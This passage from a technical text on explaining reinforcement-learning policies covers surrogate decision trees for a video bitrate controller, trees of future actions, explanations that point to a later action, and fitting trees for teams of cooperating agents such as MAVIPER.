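| 1,200 | 3.05 | 0 | −1.30 | 1.75 |
| 1,850 | 3.70 | −3.01 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 4,300 | 6.15 | −24.08 | −4.90 | −22.83 |

A tree fitted to this policy would show only that it picks 1,850 kbps. The table shows that this choice causes a stall with a 3.01-point penalty, and that 1,200 kbps would avoid the stall but lose 1.95 points through lower quality and changes in quality. It also shows why dropping to 300 kbps would be worse. However, these figures are only as good as the throughput forecast behind them, which someone has to supply for a real connection.

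#### Trees of future actions

Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, use a different kind of tree, in which the nodes are future actions instead of tests. It begins with the current state:

1. A simulator makes many copies of this state and applies the teacher's action to all of them. Chance makes the copies develop differently.
2. The method groups the copies by the action that the teacher would take next. Each group becomes a branch.
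3. If there would be too many branches, the method keeps the most common actions. It moves the remaining copies to whichever of these actions the teacher considers least bad for them.
4. The simulator applies each branch's action to its copies, and the procedure repeats up to a set number of steps.

Each node shows the action, the probability of reaching that node and the expected return. In one example, a planner distributing vaccines among cities can see which steps will probably follow before approving the next one. The tree can also control the system, with the teacher choosing only among the actions in the tree. This guarantees that the system follows one of the displayed courses of action, but it needs a new tree when it reaches the end of a branch.

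The third step makes the tree a less accurate description of the teacher. Copies that move to another branch follow an action the teacher would not have chosen, so what happens to them afterwards no longer predicts the teacher's behaviour. If 5% of the copies move at each of ten steps, only about 60% follow the teacher all the way. Users can set a stricter limit on these deviations, but the tree then needs more branches. The tree also covers only what can follow from one starting state, so it supplements an ordinary surrogate tree rather than replacing it.

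#### Explaining an action by a later one

People often explain an action by what it makes possible. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) collected 240 explanations from 30 people who had watched programs play StarCraft II. Participants most often mentioned the program's actions and features of the game, and future actions came third. One participant wrote that the program wants barracks so that it can train soldiers.

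The paper's method combines three models to produce such explanations. A surrogate tree supplies the conditions for the current action. A causal graph shows which features the actions affect and how those features lead to rewards. A recurrent network, trained on recorded sequences of actions, predicts the later action that the current one enables. For a bitrate controller, an explanation might be that it picks 300 kbps because the buffer is low, so that it can pick 2,850 kbps a few chunks later and improve picture quality.

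In a study with 90 people and three scenarios, these explanations did better than two other kinds on how well participants could predict the program's actions and how satisfied they were with the explanations. This is stronger evidence of usefulness than most surrogate trees have, but the method has drawbacks for anyone looking for faults. Somebody has to supply the causal graph for each task, as Mern and colleagues point out about an earlier version. The method also drops any condition in the tree that is not on the graph's causal path for the action. If a policy relies on a shortcut that the graph treats as irrelevant, the final explanation will leave it out, even though the tree may show it.

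The surrogate tree also has only as many leaves as there are actions. If each action has one leaf, the tree cannot show that a policy picks 300 kbps for two separate reasons, such as a short buffer and a slow connection.

### Several agents

When several agents work together, copying each one separately can break their coordination. Suppose that two robots have to cover two targets, and that their networks always send them to different ones. A small tree replaces each network and picks the wrong target in 10% of situations. The team's success then depends on when these mistakes happen:

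- If both trees make their mistakes in the same situations, the robots swap targets. They still cover both, and the team succeeds every time.
- If the mistakes are independent, exactly one robot goes to the wrong target in 18% of situations, and the team succeeds in 82%.
- If the trees never make a mistake at the same time, the team succeeds in only 80%.

Each tree has a fidelity of 0.9 in all three cases, so fitting one tree at a time does not favor trees that work well together. In a larger team, it is more likely that at least one tree will differ from its network. The drone trees in the previous section, which the researchers fitted separately, match their networks in 97.9% of decisions. If their mistakes were independent, all five trees would match their networks in only about 90% of steps.

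*MAVIPER* compares two ways of training decision trees for multiple agents. The simpler algorithm, IVIPER, applies VIPER to each agent separately, while MAVIPER trains the trees together to capture how the agents coordinate. In three simulated environments with moving particles, both generally did better than the comparison methods, and agents using jointly trained trees coordinated better than those using separately trained ones.

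Joint training may bring back the conflict between control and explanation. The robots that swap targets work perfectly as a team, but each tree still mispredicts its own network in a tenth of all situations. The team's success would not reveal these errors, so an analyst who wants to explain the networks also has to measure each tree's fidelity.
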